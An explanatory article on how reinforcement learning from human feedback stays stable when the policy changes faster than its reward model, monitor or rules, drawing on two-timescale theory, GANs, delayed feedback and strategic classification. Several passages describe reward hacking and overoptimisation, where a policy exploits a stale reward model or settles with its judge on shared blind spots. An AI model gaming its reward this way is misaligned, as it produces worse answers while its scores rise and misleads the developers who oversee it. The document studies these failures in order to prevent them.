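# Stability of AI training when the model learns faster than its reward model, monitor or rules are revised

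## Two loops running at different speeds

Companies build AI assistants by taking a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and training it further until people find its answers useful. In much of this further training, the model writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and a single run may update it thousands of times.

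The policy changes much more often than the systems and rules used to judge it. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human or AI judgements of which answers are better. Many developers also run a monitor, a system that inspects outputs or actions for unwanted behaviour. The developer rules, which are the written standards for what to reward, monitor, pause or release, govern both. The policy changes in a fast loop, while people revise the reward model, monitor and rules in a slow loop. The revision interval is the number of policy updates, or the time, between one revision in the slow loop and the next.

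### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known procedure of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Two OpenAI papers did much to set its standard form. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general requests and produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3.

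The procedure starts with a model already trained on examples written by people. For each prompt, developers sample two or more answers and ask human labellers which are better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even the rankings themselves are noisy.

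Next comes the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links these scores to the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers score the same, the formula predicts an even split. If one answer leads by one point, the formula predicts that labellers will prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten to every score therefore changes no prediction. A score of 4 means nothing by itself, and scores from an old and a new reward model can be compared only after putting them on a common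 scale.

Then the fast loop begins. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm nudges the policy towards what scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability under the starting model. The average of the log term over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved. The deduction is called the KL penalty. Suppose training has made an answer 20 times more probable. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.05 the answer loses about 0.15 points.

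Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The penalty limits the damage from a wrong score but doesn't correct it. If training ran all the way to the optimum, each answer's probability would be its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a common factor. With β at 0.05, an answer that the reward model overrates by a tenth of a point would end up about seven times more probable, relative to other answers, than it should be. If the answer were overrated by half a point, the factor would be about 22,000. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but small errors in the score can still cause large errors in behaviour.

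Training practice has changed since InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a larger set of training methods, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies the book, adds that many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use have dropped the KL penalty, and that checkable rewards are much less prone to the problem described next. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. These checkers also need revising, so they belong in the slow loop with the reward models.

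### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model approximates what people want, and training optimises for its score. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one fixed reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asked human labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With harder training, the labellers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the hardest training its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

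Human labels are too expensive for mapping that curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. They took a large reward model, declared its scores to be the truth, and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against a small model and read off the gold score as they went. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

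gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The curve climbs, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and comes down. Nobody in the experiment made a mistake halfway through, and the small reward model was the same at the end as at the start. The policy had simply moved to a place where the scores no longer meant much.

In the same experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. At the same distance from the initial policy, policies trained with the penalty had no better gold scores than policies trained without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. A policy of 6 billion parameters also reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, so the larger one did not overoptimise more. Both policies are small by present standards, so this result is not a reliable guide to today's systems.

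A gold reward model is itself a fixed reward model, so it doesn't capture how people's preferences change or how their judgment varies from day to day.

The natural remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Early RLHF work allowed for this. Stiennon and colleagues described their steps as a cycle, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the reward-model and policy steps could be repeated continuously. In practice, though, most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

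### What changes in the slow loop, and how late

Of the three objects in the slow loop, the reward model usually changes most often, because revising it takes some new comparisons and a training job. Monitors tend to change less often, because improving one requires examples of the misbehaviour, which are rare if things are going well, and a check that the new version doesn't give its operators too many false alarms. Developer rules tend to change least often, since people have to agree on them. This order is only a rule of thumb. After an incident, a company can rewrite a rule in a day and leave its reward model unchanged for months.

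The reward model, monitor and rules also affect the policy in different ways. Every policy update uses the reward model's scores. A monitor often runs outside training, flagging or blocking what the model does, unless developers feed its verdicts into the reward. A rule affects the policy only after someone turns it into labelling instructions, labellers apply them to a batch of data, and the reward model is trained on those labels.

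Revisions can be frequent and still come late. Feedback delay is the time from a behaviour's first appearance to a revision that takes account of it. A team that retrains its reward model every week on comparisons collected three weeks earlier has a revision interval of one week and a feedback delay of at least three weeks. Retraining more often would do little to shorten the delay.

### Three things called "reward-model drift"

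People use the phrase for three different problems, and a spam filter has all of them.

Suppose the filter worked well in January and nobody has updated it since, but senders have found new wording that gets their mail through. Staleness is the same problem in training. An unchanged reward model or monitor loses accuracy because the policy now produces different outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes how, in RLHF, a fixed reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Liu and colleagues also report that many reward models still do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problem or reasoning.

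Staleness is common but not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a fixed judge through reinforcement learning of a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the judge's stated probabilities with an answer key over 25,600 samples per run. The average gap between stated probability and accuracy was 0.074, about half that of a more conventional judge built on the same base model, and the difference between reward and truth stayed flat over training. The study covered one small policy on questions with right answers, so it is weak evidence about tone or tact, where no answer key exists.

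Now suppose the filter retrains itself every night and treats whatever it left in the inbox as wanted mail. If a scam gets through, the filter trains on it as an example of wanted mail, which makes the next scam more likely to get through. This is degradation, a loss of accuracy caused by the judge's own updates. Updating the filter twice a night would make the degradation worse.

An accurate reward model can also become wrong because people or developers want something new, which is called target change. Suppose the owner of the inbox loses her job, and the recruiters' letters she used to delete are now the ones she most wants to see. The filter still predicts her old choices perfectly, but she would now choose differently. Small changes of this kind happen all the time, and *Lecture 8* of the same course notes that people's preferences shift during labelling as well as after it.

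The three problems need different remedies. Staleness requires new labels on current outputs, or a policy that changes more slowly. Degradation requires independent labels, meaning human judgements, answer keys or checks that come from neither the policy nor the reward model under revision. Target change requires new instructions to labellers and probably discarding some old data, because retraining on all the data collected so far, as Stiennon and colleagues did during their project, preserves the old preferences along with the new. Retraining more often when accuracy falls addresses, on its own, at most one of these problems.

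### Stability and how training loses it

We call training stable if behaviour returns towards what was intended after a disturbance or a revision. Ziegler and colleagues provided a small working example when they applied RLHF to language models in 2019. As Lambert recounts, they chose a target distance from the starting model and used a controller to keep the policy near that distance by adjusting β, the weight of the KL penalty. The controller raised β to pull the policy back when it had moved too far and lowered β when it had stayed too close. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%, so a single odd measurement could not destabilise the run.

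That controller stabilised distance, which is easy to measure. Quality is harder to measure, and a run can look stable while quality is poor. Wang and colleagues describe policies and their judges adapting to each other until they settle on shared blind spots. At that point every monitored curve is flat, but the system has still failed by the definition above, because nobody intended the outcome it settled on.

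Training can become unstable when the policy exploits the reward model between revisions. The reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps training against it, and overoptimisation begins before anyone updates the reward model.

Another is oscillation, where each side keeps reacting to the other's earlier behaviour. The same thing happens in a shower with slow pipes, when you turn up the heat, feel no change, turn it up further and then get scalded. Suppose an assistant's answers grow too long and the developer trains a new reward model that favours short ones. The policy's answers become curt within days. But the comparisons already in the queue date from the long-winded period, so the next revision favours brevity even more. By the time labellers hear complaints about curtness, the correction back towards longer answers is overdue and too large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from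 Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this affects the policy, which trains in an environment that keeps changing when the reward model changes alongside it.

In the remaining failure, the reward model's own updates make it worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the policy's outputs become the reward model's next training data. A change to the policy therefore affects both its current score and the next reward model, but ordinary training accounts only for the effect on the score. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, these outputs fill the next training set, and retraining reinforces the reward model's errors. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse, and found it especially likely when the reward model is too small to represent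 what people really value. The collapse occurs even though their analysis assumes that the reward model catches up almost completely between policy updates, which is about as fast as revision can be. Their experiments were small, using a language model with one billion parameters.

If a developer waits a long time between revisions of the slow loop, the policy trains on known errors thousands of times. Several companies took a middle course with their early assistants and updated the reward model in rounds. Revising much more often has drawbacks that are easy to underestimate. Each revision then relies on fewer new labels, which makes it noisier. If labellers agree 73% of the time, a batch of 100 comparisons measures even that agreement rate only to within about nine percentage points either way, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons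 did barely better than chance. Adding the new labels to a large existing set reduces this problem, but a small batch then hardly changes the reward model. Frequent revisions can also overshoot if the developer makes each correction before the effect of the last one is visible.

Each revision also produces a new, untested reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises checking the trained system against held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks, because a high reward-model score is not enough. A team that replaces its reward model every day has one day to run these checks. A quicker substitute is to measure the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set, but Liu and colleagues warn that this may not match how the model performs once a policy is training against it.

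## What the mathematics says about the gap between the speeds

Since the 1990s mathematicians have studied pairs of learners that run at different speeds, a subject called two-timescale stochastic approximation. Stochastic approximation means learning by many small corrections, each based on a noisy measurement, and ordinary neural-network training is an example. In the two-timescale version, the algorithm adjusts two sets of numbers at once, each correction depends on both sets, and one set changes in much smaller steps than the other. Vivek Borkar published the basic convergence theorem in 1997. Its conditions are strict, and much of the later work is about weakening them.

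### Two coupled updates

Let y stand for the policy's parameters and x for the parameters of the judge, meaning whatever scores the policy. The updates are

y(n+1) = y(n) + a(n) · [ G(x(n), y(n)) + noise ]

x(n+1) = x(n) + b(n) · [ H(x(n), y(n)) + noise ]

where G and H are the average directions in which training pushes the policy and the judge. The step sizes a(n) and b(n) both shrink towards zero, but b(n) shrinks faster, so the ratio b(n)/a(n) also goes to zero. One such schedule is a(n) = 1/n^(2/3) and b(n) = 1/n. After a thousand updates the judge's steps are a tenth the size of the policy's, and after a million they are a hundredth.

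If the judge were fixed at x, the policy would settle at some response ŷ(x). If the judge instead changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to ŷ(x) as x drifts. The judge's path then depends approximately only on H(x, ŷ(x)), where x is the only unknown. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a loop inside a loop, except that the outer loop doesn't wait for the inner one to finish. A hard question about two learners becomes two easier ones: whether the policy settles if the judge is fixed, and whether the judge settles if the policy always responds at once.

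The policy stays slightly behind its target because the target keeps moving. Suppose each update removes 1% of the distance between them, while the judge's movement shifts the target by 0.001. The distance stops changing when these two effects cancel, at 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the judge moved half as fast, the distance would also halve, to 0.05.

In an RLHF run with a weak KL penalty, a slight change in the reward model's scores makes a large change in the ideal response that the policy is trained toward. After a small revision of the reward model, the policy may therefore need many updates to catch up.

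The theorems give conditions under which the policy and reward model settle, but they don't show that the policy's answers are good at that point. ŷ(x) is the policy trained all the way against the current reward model, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality peaked well before that stage and then fell.

### Which side is usually fast

Most of this theory comes from work on actor-critic methods, where the policy learns more slowly than the model that evaluates it. The policy is called the actor, and the critic is a second model that estimates how much reward the current policy will collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the standard result, due to Konda and Tsitsiklis, that convergence requires the critic to learn faster than the actor, so that the actor has roughly correct estimates at each step.

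A reward model does a different job from a critic, so this doesn't show that reward models should be updated faster than policies. A critic predicts a reward that something else has defined, and its predictions can be checked against the rewards that arrive. A reward model supplies the reward itself, and somebody has to pay for the labels that correct it. Even in actor-critic methods the critic isn't always the faster of the two, since *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) mentions an algorithm that swaps the speeds.

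Prytula (2026), in *Global attractors and fast-slow reduction for finite-state actor-critic mean dynamics*, adds a third moving part, the data. In a recommendation system, the policy chooses what people see, people change in response, and their behaviour becomes the next training data. Prytula treats the distribution of user states as the fast variable and compares it with the distribution that would result if the policy stood still. The gap between them is at most

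C · ( exp(−γt/δ) · initial gap + δ )

where δ is small when the data respond quickly, γ measures how quickly the population forgets its past, and C is a constant for the stretch of time in question. The first term fades. The second is the lag from the 1% example, and the bound leaves room for it as long as the policy keeps changing.

The proof requires a finite number of states, a linear critic with a term that keeps its values small, and policy parameters confined to a box. Prytula points out that the box can create false resting points at its edges, where the parameters stop moving even though moving past the edge would increase the reward.

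### The conditions, and where large networks fail them

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, checked each of Borkar's conditions for neural networks. Some are easily met, but others rule out most of the models that companies train.

The step sizes have to shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The first condition lets the learner move any distance, and the second makes the noise eventually average out. A real run ends after some thousands of updates, and its reward model may change three or four times, in large jumps, so we can infer little about such a run from a theorem about the limit.

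The updates also have to be Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the parameters changes the update by at most a proportionate amount. Heusel and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs don't meet this condition. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Networks with smoother units can meet the condition.

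The most demanding condition concerns the response ŷ(x). *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) requires the average fast update to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such an update has a single resting point. No ordinary neural network meets this condition, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives different parameters that compute the same function. Heusel and colleagues use a weaker condition, which requires the policy to settle only when it starts near enough to a given resting point. This is more believable, but nobody can check how near is near enough in a model with billions of parameters. The problem is somewhat smaller for behaviour than for parameters, because with a KL penalty only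 one set of output probabilities is ideal for a given reward model.

Noise must average to zero, given everything that has happened so far. Random disagreement among labellers meets this condition. If the labellers all overrate long answers, their shared bias violates it, and no choice of step sizes will average that bias away.

Finally, the parameters must stay bounded. Papers in this field call that property alone "stability", which is much weaker than a return to intended behaviour after a disturbance. Borkar's 1997 theorem assumed it, as did many later ones. Mahadevan and colleagues proved it for coupled updates with Markovian noise, where each measurement depends on the one before, as successive moves in a game do. Earlier proofs needed independent noise, a fast side that did not influence the slow one, or a rule that pushed stray parameters back inside a fixed region. Mahadevan and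 colleagues instead bounded the fast side by the largest value the slow side had reached so far. They apply the result to a method for estimating values with a linear model, which is very different from a language model.

Singh and colleagues cover the case where what the system learns alters the data it sees next. In their general result, when the judge and policy settle well, the lag of the fast side after n updates shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many updates. However, they let the data depend on the slow side, which suits an actor-critic method, where the policy is slow. In RLHF the policy is the fast side and also produces the data, so the theorem doesn't directly apply.

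Even where all the conditions hold, the fast side's noise affects the slow side, because the policy never stops fluctuating around its response. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Sarkar and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses this effect. Errors in opposite directions cancel over time if the judge's update depends on them proportionally, but a bias builds up if the update depends on their size regardless of direction. With the schedule above, and ignoring constants, the typical error of the slow variable after a million updates would be about 0.01 in the worst case the paper considers, instead of 0.001. In a simplified model, the paper removes the bias by tracking it with a running average, at a speed between the other two, and subtracting it. Doing the same in general is harder because it requires some estimate of ŷ(x), which is unknown during training.

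### How large the gap has to be

A ratio that goes to zero doesn't help someone choose a schedule. In *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, Fiez and Ratliff (2020) asked whether a fixed ratio is enough for convergence. They studied zero-sum games, in which the judge adjusts x to lower a quantity f and the policy adjusts y to raise it, learning τ times as fast as the judge.

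Fiez and Ratliff look for a strict local minmax equilibrium. At such a point, no small change would improve the policy against the current judge, and no small change would improve the judge (the "leader" in game theory) once the policy has responded to it. Earlier work had shown that when both sides learn at the same speed, training can drift away from a good equilibrium or settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium. It had also shown that both problems disappear as τ, the ratio of the policy's learning speed to the judge's, grows without limit. Fiez and Ratliff proved that for any point where both sides' updates are zero and certain second derivatives don't vanish, there is a finite threshold for τ. Above that threshold, training always returns to the point after a small disturbance if and only if the point is a strict local minmax equilibrium.

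A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Take one number on each side and

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4

With very small steps, the judge descends and the policy ascends according to

dx/dt = x − 2y

dy/dt = τ · (2x − y/2)

For a given x, the policy does best at y = 4x. Substituting this into f gives 3.5x², which is lowest at x = 0, so (0, 0) is the equilibrium. But if the policy were frozen at y = 0, the judge's equation would be dx/dt = x, and x would grow away from zero. Only the policy's response brings x back. Once y reaches 4x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −7x, and x moves quickly back toward zero.

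A pair of linear equations like this settles if the trace of its matrix of coefficients is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace is 1 − τ/2 and the determinant is 3.5τ, so the pair settles only if τ is greater than 2. At τ = 4, x and y circle the equilibrium, and each circuit is about 43% as wide as the last. At τ = 2 the circuits stay the same width, and at τ = 1 each is 2.3 times as wide as the one before. If the policy's speed is fixed, speeding up the judge from a quarter of the policy's speed to the same speed makes training diverge instead of settling.

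A policy that learns too slowly can also get stuck at a bad point. If f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2 instead, the policy's score when x is zero is y²/2, so y = 0 is the worst it can do. The trace is now τ − 2 and the determinant is 2τ, so training holds the policy at this worst score when τ is below 2, but not when τ is above 2. Fiez and Ratliff also proved in general that a stable point that isn't an equilibrium becomes unstable once τ is large enough.

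This applies to reward models less than it might seem. The result in the first example depends entirely on the term −x²/2, which makes the judge diverge when the policy is frozen. With the opposite sign, the trace becomes −1 − τ/2, which is negative at every speed. A reward model fitted to a fixed batch of comparisons, by contrast, normally settles. Its training also isn't a zero-sum game with the policy, because it rewards agreement with labels, not low scores for the policy.

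Suppose that each side settles when the other is held still, and that the game need not be zero-sum. With one number on each side, the ratio of speeds τ no longer affects stability, because the trace is always negative and τ multiplies the determinant without changing its sign. Stability depends instead on whether the two sides reinforce each other's errors more strongly than each side corrects its own. If they do, as with the spam filter that trains on its own inbox, the errors grow at every ratio of speeds, and slowing the judge down only delays the failure. With many numbers on each side, the ratio can matter again, so this result gives a reason to doubt the first example but does not prove that speed is harmless.

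The threshold cannot be computed in practice. Fiez and Ratliff's method uses a matrix of second derivatives, and the number of rows is the product of the two sides' parameter counts. For two networks with a billion parameters each, that is 10^18 rows.

### Image generators, where the judge runs faster

The best-known test of separate speeds on real networks comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator produces images, a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real photographs, and each trains against the other. The generator corresponds to the policy and the discriminator to the judge. Heusel and colleagues gave each side its own learning rate, usually making the discriminator the fast side in the theory's sense. They reasoned that the discriminator has to learn a new pattern before it can pass it on to the generator. If the generator changes too quickly, it keeps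 giving the discriminator new kinds of images before using what the discriminator has already learned.

Fréchet inception distance measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. In WGAN-GP, a type of GAN, setting the discriminator's learning rate to three times the generator's lowered the distance from 29.3 to 24.8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from 20.5 to 9.5 on pictures of bedrooms. The comparison runs used equal rates but updated the discriminator five times for each generator update, so the discriminator also had an advantage in those runs.

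With an older design, DCGAN, the best rates were higher for the generator than for the discriminator. On pictures of celebrities' faces the generator's rate was 50 times the discriminator's, and the distance still fell from 21.4 to 12.5. Heusel and colleagues argue that this doesn't contradict the theory, because the theory depends on how much each side disturbs the other, which a learning rate doesn't measure directly. They are probably right, but if the learning rates don't show which side is effectively faster, nobody can use the theory to decide which rate to raise. Heusel and colleagues tuned the rates separately for each experiment.

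Their toy problem supports the same conclusion. The two sides diverged when both rates were 0.01, but converged when the rates were a hundred times apart. This held whichever side was slower, though one order took longer. In Fiez and Ratliff's own GAN experiments, a gap between the rates could also help, and the best gap depended on how strongly they regularised the discriminator.

A GAN's judge, the discriminator, can be updated quickly because the training program automatically produces independent labels, recording which images are photographs and which came from the generator. Every update therefore uses correct labels for the generator's latest output. Reward models have no automatic source of correct labels, so updating one at the same pace would mean reusing old comparisons, training on labels from other models, or paying people to label far more than anyone does now. The success of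 fast discriminators is good evidence that a judge can learn quickly, but only when it has fresh, correct labels.

### When corrections arrive late

All the results so far assume that each update uses the current state of the other side. In the slow loop, people collect comparisons, check them and train the reward model on them, and by then the policy has changed. This delay can destabilise a loop that would otherwise be stable.

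Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let e(k) be the error in the policy's behaviour just before revision k, for instance how much too long its answers are. Assume that the policy fully catches up with the reward model between revisions, and that each revision removes a fraction g of the error as measured m revisions ago:

e(k+1) = e(k) − g · e(k−m)

With no delay, m is 0 and any g between 0 and 2 works. With a delay, the errors die out only if g is positive and below

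2 · sin( π / (2(2m+1)) )

which is 1 for m = 1, about 0.62 for m = 2 and about 0.35 for m = 4.

The formula comes from work on a different machine learning problem, training large networks across many chips without making the chips wait for one another. In the method described in *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), each correction uses parameters several steps old. For a simple bowl-shaped problem, the update has the same form as the equation above, plus noise. Substituting e(k) = z^k to find the limit turns the equation into z^(m+1) − z^m + g = 0. The errors die out when every solution z has size below 1. As g rises from zero, the first solutions to reach size 1 do so at an angle of π/(2m+1), where g equals the value given by the formula. This angle means that, at the limit, one full swing of the error takes 4m + 2 revisions.

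Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the same limit and tested it on a real network. They trained VGG-11, an image classifier, until it had settled, then introduced delays and looked for the largest learning rate at which it remained stable. That rate fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts for all but the shortest delays. Ordinary momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, lowered the limit. Neither paper involved revising a reward model, so the equation applies here only to the extent that a developer's corrections behave as it describes.

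Now suppose that it takes 8 days for a measurement to reach a revision, however often the developer revises. Revising more often then means that more revisions fit inside the delay:

| Revision every | m | g must be below | Is g = 0.5 stable? | Limit on correction per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1 | 1.00 | yes | 12.5% |
| 4 days | 2 | 0.62 | yes | 15% |
| 2 days | 4 | 0.35 | no | 17% |
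| 1 day | 8 | 0.18 | no | 18% |

If the developer makes a revision every 8 days with g = 0.5, an error of 1 that appears on day 0 overshoots to −0.25 after about a month and then fades. With a revision every 2 days and the same g, the error reaches −1.75 around day 20 and +2.9 around day 38, and it keeps growing. This happens because each revision is meant to remove half of the measured error, but the measurements don't yet include the previous four corrections.

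Smaller corrections restore stability. At one revision every 2 days, g = 0.3 is stable. But the developer gains little from revising more often. The last column of the table gives the limit on g divided by the number of days between revisions. Going from one revision every 8 days to one every day raises this daily limit only from 12.5% to 18% of the measured error, and even continuous revision would keep it just under 20%. Cutting the delay itself from 8 days to 4, while revising every 4 days, would double the original daily limit to 25%.

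A developer can also keep count of corrections that haven't shown up in the measurements yet and subtract them before deciding on the next one. Control engineers call this a Smith predictor. An exact count would bring the limit on g back to 2, but it requires knowing in advance how much each revision will change the policy's behaviour.

Real delays vary, which makes stability harder to guarantee. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) covers delays that change from step to step but never exceed k revisions. If the corrections also meet one further condition, it gives a safe limit on their size of k^k/(k+1)^(k+1). For k = 4 that is about 0.08, less than a quarter of the limit for a fixed delay of 4. The lower limit is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so larger corrections may well be stable, though the developer can't count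 on it.

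## Strategic classification: who adapts to whom when both sides learn

A bank that scores loan applicants has much the same problem as a developer with a reward model. Applicants learn what raises the score and act on it, for instance by opening extra credit cards, and the score then predicts repayment less well. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. In the standard version, the bank, which game theorists call the leader, sets a scoring rule first, and the applicants, called the followers, adapt to it at once. The leader's equilibrium is the outcome when the bank picks the rule that works best after applicants have adapted.

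Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn gradually. Applicants reconsider their data at a fixed pace, and whether the bank updates its rule more or less often than they do determines which side leads.

### The faster side follows

Suppose the bank revises its rule once a year and applicants adjust every week. By the next revision, applicants have settled on their best response to the current rule, so the bank is the leader and should choose each rule with their best response to it in mind.

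Now suppose the bank refits its rule every night and applicants change their data once a month. For most of the month, an applicant who opens three credit cards faces a rule already refitted to people with extra cards. Applicants then benefit from choosing the change that draws the best reaction from the bank, so they lead and the bank follows. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and logged back on.

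The model divides time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once and the faster side updates τ times. A slow bank doesn't know how applicants will respond, so it tries slightly altered rules, waits, and moves towards those that did better. If its loss after the response has a single valley, and applicants nearly settle within each epoch, its average excess loss over T epochs shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4). At that rate, a tenfold improvement could take 10,000 times as many epochs. A fast bank only needs to refit its rule to the current data. As τ and then T grow, average losses approach those of the equilibrium in which applicants lead. This requires applicants to learn well enough that, in the long run, no single fixed choice would have served them better, counting the bank's reaction.

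Both the bank and the applicants can do better when the applicants lead, as the paper's linear example shows. The example has one feature, measured in standard deviations, with a true weight of 1, and every applicant can inflate it by up to 2. If they inflate it by m, a bank that refits will lower the weight to 1/(1 + m²), because the inflation adds error. The applicants gain m times the weight, or m/(1 + m²), which is highest at m = 1. Applicants who lead therefore inflate by 1 and gain 0.5. A bank that leads has to assume they will inflate by the full 2, so it sets the weight at 0.2, and the applicants do inflate by 2 but gain only 0.4. Apart from unavoidable noise, the bank's loss is 0.25 when the applicants lead and 0.4 when the bank leads. If applicants can inflate the feature by at most 1, the order makes no difference.

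This example depends on the bank being unable to subtract a constant from its predictions, because doing so would cancel an inflation that is the same for everyone. Zrnic and colleagues also proved a version for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In that version, only applicants with bad outcomes alter their data, so subtracting a constant wouldn't undo the effect. Both sides still do at least as well when applicants lead as when the bank leads.

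The paper simulates the logistic case with 100 artificial data points, 50,000 epochs and 200 fast updates per epoch. When 10% or 50% of applicants had good outcomes and the limit on inflation was 2, both sides did clearly better with applicants leading. With 90% good outcomes, or a limit of 1, the two equilibria coincided. Another set of runs replaced the limit with a penalty for changing one's data, and the difference again narrowed as the penalty rose. Nobody has shown that real applicants behave this way, and the paper does not settle how the reversed order would affect the people being scored.

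A developer who revises a reward model once per several thousand policy updates is in the slow bank's position. But the slow bank in the theorem chooses each rule for its effect after applicants have responded, while developers usually just fit the reward model to comparisons of recent outputs. Another branch of the same research studies this simpler approach.

### Retraining on data that react

A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. A bank that rates a borrower as risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when someone repeatedly deploys a model and refits it to the resulting data.

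Their answer depends on three constants. The sensitivity ε limits how much the model affects the data. If the model's parameters change by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd, measured by the average distance data points would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness β limits how much the data affect the fit, because moving a data point by a distance s changes the slope of the loss by at most βs. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss bends upwards around its minimum, so a high γ means a sharply defined best fit.

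Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

A model is at a stable point when it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Changing the model by d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, which in turn moves the best fit by at most βεd/γ. So if εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point.

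The smallest example has one number θ, which predicts the average of some quantity, and the average responds to the prediction as 1 + εθ. With squared error β and γ are both 1, and each retraining sets

θ' = 1 + εθ

Starting from θ = 0:

| ε | Successive values of θ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, … | converges to 2 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, … | runs away |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, … | swings ever wider |

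In the last row, the data move in the opposite direction from the prediction, as when drivers respond to a forecast of light traffic by filling the road. Sensitivity is defined by the size of the change regardless of its direction, so this row violates the condition as much as the one above it.

The two failures need different remedies. Suppose each revision goes only halfway to the new best fit. With ε = −1.2, the values become 0.5, 0.45, 0.455 and settle almost immediately. With ε = 1.2, they become 0.5, 1.05, 1.66 and still grow without limit, though more slowly than with full revisions.

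Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit simulator built from about 18,000 real loan records, in which simulated applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. They also tested a version that takes one small step per round instead of refitting fully. This version converged for small values of ε, even though none of the values they tried met the condition under which they had proved it would converge. Breaking such a condition therefore doesn't mean that training will fail.

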